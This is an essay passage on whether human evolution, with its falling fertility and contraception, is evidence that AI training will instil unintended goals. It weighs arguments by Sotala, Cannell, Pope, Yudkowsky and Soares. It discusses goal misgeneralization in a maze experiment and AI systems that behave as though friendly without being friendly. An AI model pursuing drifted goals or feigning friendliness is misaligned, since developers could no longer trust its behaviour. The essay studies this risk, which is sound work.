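If taller giraffes have more young, average height rises in proportion to how strongly height affects the number of young. Similarly, a parameter changes most when changing it would most improve the score. But we can't predict from these rules what goals will result, because two processes could both raise a score and still produce minds that want very different things.

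The human case is also much better evidence that an AI's behaviour may drift than that it will. The writer Kaj Sotala, one of Soares's critics, accepts that a system's behaviour could drift by some unknown amount when its situation changes, but he rejects the stronger claim that human history shows AI will by default drift catastrophically far.

### Was fitness ever the target?

Sotala's main reply, from 2023, is that fitness measures how strongly selection acts on a trait and is not what is being selected for. He imagines someone who likes pale moths and lets them breed more often than dark ones. In his example, the gene variant for paleness leaves 45 copies in the next generation for each copy in this one, while the variant for darkness leaves 32.5. Those numbers are the variants' fitnesses, but the breeder was selecting for paleness, and it would be odd to say she was selecting for fitness.

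The traits that selection favours keep changing. Selection favoured dark moths in sooty English cities, then pale ones when the air became cleaner. Some bacteria make a toxin that helps them kill their rivals, along with an antidote that protects them from it. Once all the survivors have the antidote, making the toxin wastes energy, so selection disfavours it.

*Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) supports this view of fitness. It compares four definitions and argues that, on each of them, fitness can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection. Biologists could therefore state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

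Sotala concludes that selection gave people many particular desires, which they still have, and a way of weighing them against each other. In his view, modern people are still doing what selection shaped them to do. Choosing to have fewer children is not new, since foragers also limited their families, sometimes by infanticide. He adds that an AI might keep its intended goal more reliably than people kept any single one, because developers can reward the same thing throughout training, whereas what selection favoured kept changing.

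Dynomight disagrees that selection favoured the separate desires in their own right. If someone who is brilliant at making attractive people laugh never has children, the genes that contributed to that talent will not spread. Selection favoured a sense of humour only as far as it led to descendants, just as it favoured dark moths only while being dark helped them leave descendants. Infanticide is also a poor comparison with the pill, because it comes after the mother has borne the burdens and dangers of pregnancy.

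Both descriptions of selection can be correct, and neither undermines the argument from human behaviour. One could reword Premise 1 as the claim that selection favoured whatever traits raised fitness at the time. Sotala says there is no reason to expect minds produced this way to aim at fitness, which is close to the argument's conclusion. His reply works better as an objection to calling human behaviour a failure, since selection never intended anything.

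Consistent rewards don't guarantee that a learner acquires the intended goal either. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI-controlled mouse in mazes, rewarding it for reaching cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. During training, going to the corner had earned the same reward as going to the cheese.

### Humanity's numbers

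Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, thinks the comparison supports the opposite conclusion. He measures success by the number of copies of human genes, and estimates that humanity has been more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape species. Brains made our ancestors' genes enormously successful, even though people now use condoms. He argues that the result would be wonderful if AI served human goals as well as brains served our genes.

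Cannell also points to the absence of ruins from earlier intelligent species. If intelligence often made species stop reproducing, some might have died out that way and left ruins behind. He recognises that we would not be here if our own species had failed in this way, but we could have found evidence that others had. The absence of ruins is weak evidence, though, because there would also be none if no other species had ever become intelligent enough to build a city.

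A commenter on Cannell's essay objects that selection favours genes that increase their share of the population, even if total numbers fall. Suppose carriers of a gene always leave 10% more offspring than other people, but the gene harms everyone as it spreads. Once everybody carries it, the harm has cut everyone's offspring by 30%. If each person originally left one descendant in the next generation, each now leaves

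1.1 × 0.7 = 0.77

The gene has spread to the whole population, which is now shrinking by nearly a quarter every generation. *Thoughts on Evo-Bio Math and Mesa-Optimization* similarly argues that selection in sexual species does not favour anything that increases the number of a gene's descendants without increasing its share of the species' descendants. Cannell replies that a gene like this could fail in the long run, because selection also acts on whole groups and species. The commenter thinks selection between groups is far weaker than selection within them.

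Whether humans count as a success therefore depends on the measure.

| Measure | Result | Evidence about people's goals |
|---|---|---|
| Population size | About eight billion people, far more than any other great ape | Weak, because people who want food, safety and sex can also multiply |
| Share of genes | Some people gain and others lose, but the shares always add up to 100% | Weak, because people can gain share by luck or carelessness |
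| Use of available options | Most people knowingly have fewer children than they could | Strong, if the option is cheap and they know about it |

Humanity's share of its own gene pool is always 100%, so that measure can't settle the dispute with Cannell. Population size shows that intelligence was good for human genes. But most of the recent growth happened because death rates fell before birth rates did, and people can want to stay alive without wanting descendants.

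Cannell's best point is that a developer may care more about what an AI achieves than about its motives. A doctor who works only for money can still cure patients. This is reassuring only while pursuing the AI's aim also achieves the developer's, as sex led to births before contraception. Cannell also objects that speculation about future technology can't support an argument from history. That is a fair reply to critics who predict that people will upload their minds to computers, but it doesn't apply to low fertility, which is already below replacement in more than half of all countries.

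### Most people do want children

Cheap contraception could have ended human reproduction, but people still have babies, and many go to great trouble to do so. *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* argues that this is surprisingly good news about how well goals survive a large increase in ability. People who could have sex without children often stop using contraception because they find raising a child meaningful, so their desires are still quite closely connected to having descendants.

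A commenter on that essay replies that nearly all men pass up a fitness gain of more than 10,000% by not donating sperm. That figure fits a man who could have hundreds of children instead of one or two. It is far too high for an applicant to a licensed British clinic, who could expect to have about a third more children, on the earlier estimate. Even that increase is large by evolutionary standards. The same commenter cites an advantage of about 5% for the gene variants that let adults digest milk, one of the strongest known cases of selection in humans.

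The desire for children is evidence against the idea that intelligence makes people completely stop pursuing what selection favoured. But the desire is limited, and the essay suggests that having 16 descendants may not feel better than having three.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that partial overlap would be enough in an AI. They think new technology will keep giving people ways to satisfy their desires without spreading their genes, and that an AI with something close to kindness might likewise find substitutes that no human would want. This is possible, but people's attachment to their children has so far survived many changes, and we can't tell from the human case which part of an AI's goals would last.

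### Is AI training really like evolution?

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, accepts that human values are almost completely different from fitness but denies that this is evidence about AI. Selection acted on genes, which shaped a brain's structure and its system of rewards. Each brain then learned for itself, and most of what it learned died with it. Pope assumes that a brain makes two small adjustments a second, which over 20 years comes to

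2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion

Selection acts only once per generation. Pope estimates that even if culture preserved just one ten-thousandth of what each generation learned, it would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes. This explains why human abilities grew so suddenly once people could pass on what they knew. AI developers already put nearly all their computing power into training a single large model, so Pope sees no similar body of lost learning that an AI could begin to preserve.

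He also denies that modern people resemble an AI trained in one setting and then used in another. A child born today learns her values in a modern home, from modern rewards, rather than arriving with a forager's finished mind, so she is more like a second system trained on different data.

In *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope adds that selection couldn't act against our ancestors for liking ice cream, because ice cream didn't exist, whereas AI developers can see a system do something they dislike and train it not to.

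These differences are serious, but they don't remove the worry. Pope allows that AI could still improve very quickly by helping with AI research or by seeking out its own training data. *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that he says humans made their own leap through the same kinds of process. In addition, developers can correct only the behaviour they notice, in situations that have already come up.

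Pope's preferred comparison, a single brain learning during its lifetime, has a similar problem. The brain's reward system shapes what people come to want, but most people would refuse a life of artificial bliss that cut them off from their families. They learned from rewards without making reward their goal. This is good news if it means an AI won't care only about its score, but it also shows that rewarding a system doesn't determine exactly what it will want.

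Since the book came out, *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* has compared AI training to turning wolves into dogs. Breeders, like AI developers, choose the environment and which behaviour to reward, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. The essay also acknowledges that a superintelligent dog might prefer to replace us with better owners. Dogs are reassuring evidence that breeding can produce tameness, but they don't show what happens when a creature comes to understand why it was bred and can plan around it.

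Yudkowsky and Soares agree that training and selection differ, but they think some of the differences make matters worse. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they note that the human genome has about three billion DNA letters, or about 750 megabytes at two bits each. Much of it is repetitive, and it has to produce a whole brain. They suggest that making people truly friendly was a simple way for so few genes to make them look friendly. Gradient descent can adjust billions or trillions of parameters directly, so it could produce friendly behaviour through a huge number of learned patterns, without any real friendliness. But the same capacity might let developers instil the goal they want more precisely than selection could.

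Another recent disagreement is about the speed of progress. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), a mostly pessimistic review of the debate, drew the response that developers can learn from each generation of models as long as progress stays gradual. A reply in the same exchange was that the lack of a sudden turn so far is a poor reason to expect that one will never come. Experience with weaker systems is useful, but it can't show what a stronger system will do with options that weaker ones lack.

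### Could selection have instilled a wish for fitness?

Nobody understood natural selection until the nineteenth century, so our ancestors had no desire for fitness itself that selection could have strengthened. Language models, by contrast, encounter concepts such as human welfare in the text they learn from. As the selective breeding essay points out, a model can already explain inclusive fitness on request, and developers can try to connect such concepts to what it does. This is probably the best reason to expect AI training to succeed where selection did not. But a model could have a concept without caring about it, just as people can understand Darwin's theory without caring about their own fitness.

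Our ancestors' ignorance of genes can't fully explain why people don't pursue fitness. They could still count grandchildren, and a wish for as many surviving grandchildren as possible would have been a good substitute for a wish for fitness. Yet most people today don't have that wish, and many would like only a few grandchildren.

In the earlier example of a foraging band, a fitness maximiser had 2.6 surviving children and a woman with ordinary desires had 2.5, an advantage of 4%. Suppose one gene could produce the maximiser's wish, and one person in 10,000 carried it. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers would grow by a factor of 1.04 each generation, so half the population would carry it after about

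ln(9,999) / ln(1.04) ≈ 235 generations

or roughly 7,000 years. That is a short time in human evolution, so either no such gene appeared or planning for grandchildren did not bring even this small advantage. Such plans take time and are easy to get wrong, while hunger, lust and affection for babies work without any planning.

If people don't deliberately pursue reproduction only because the right mutation never occurred, they are a poor guide to AI, since gradient descent doesn't have to wait for mutations. If the reason is that simple desires worked better than unreliable plans, the human case is more worrying, because an AI could also acquire simple drives early in training, when it can't yet plan well, and keep them after it has learned what its developers wanted.
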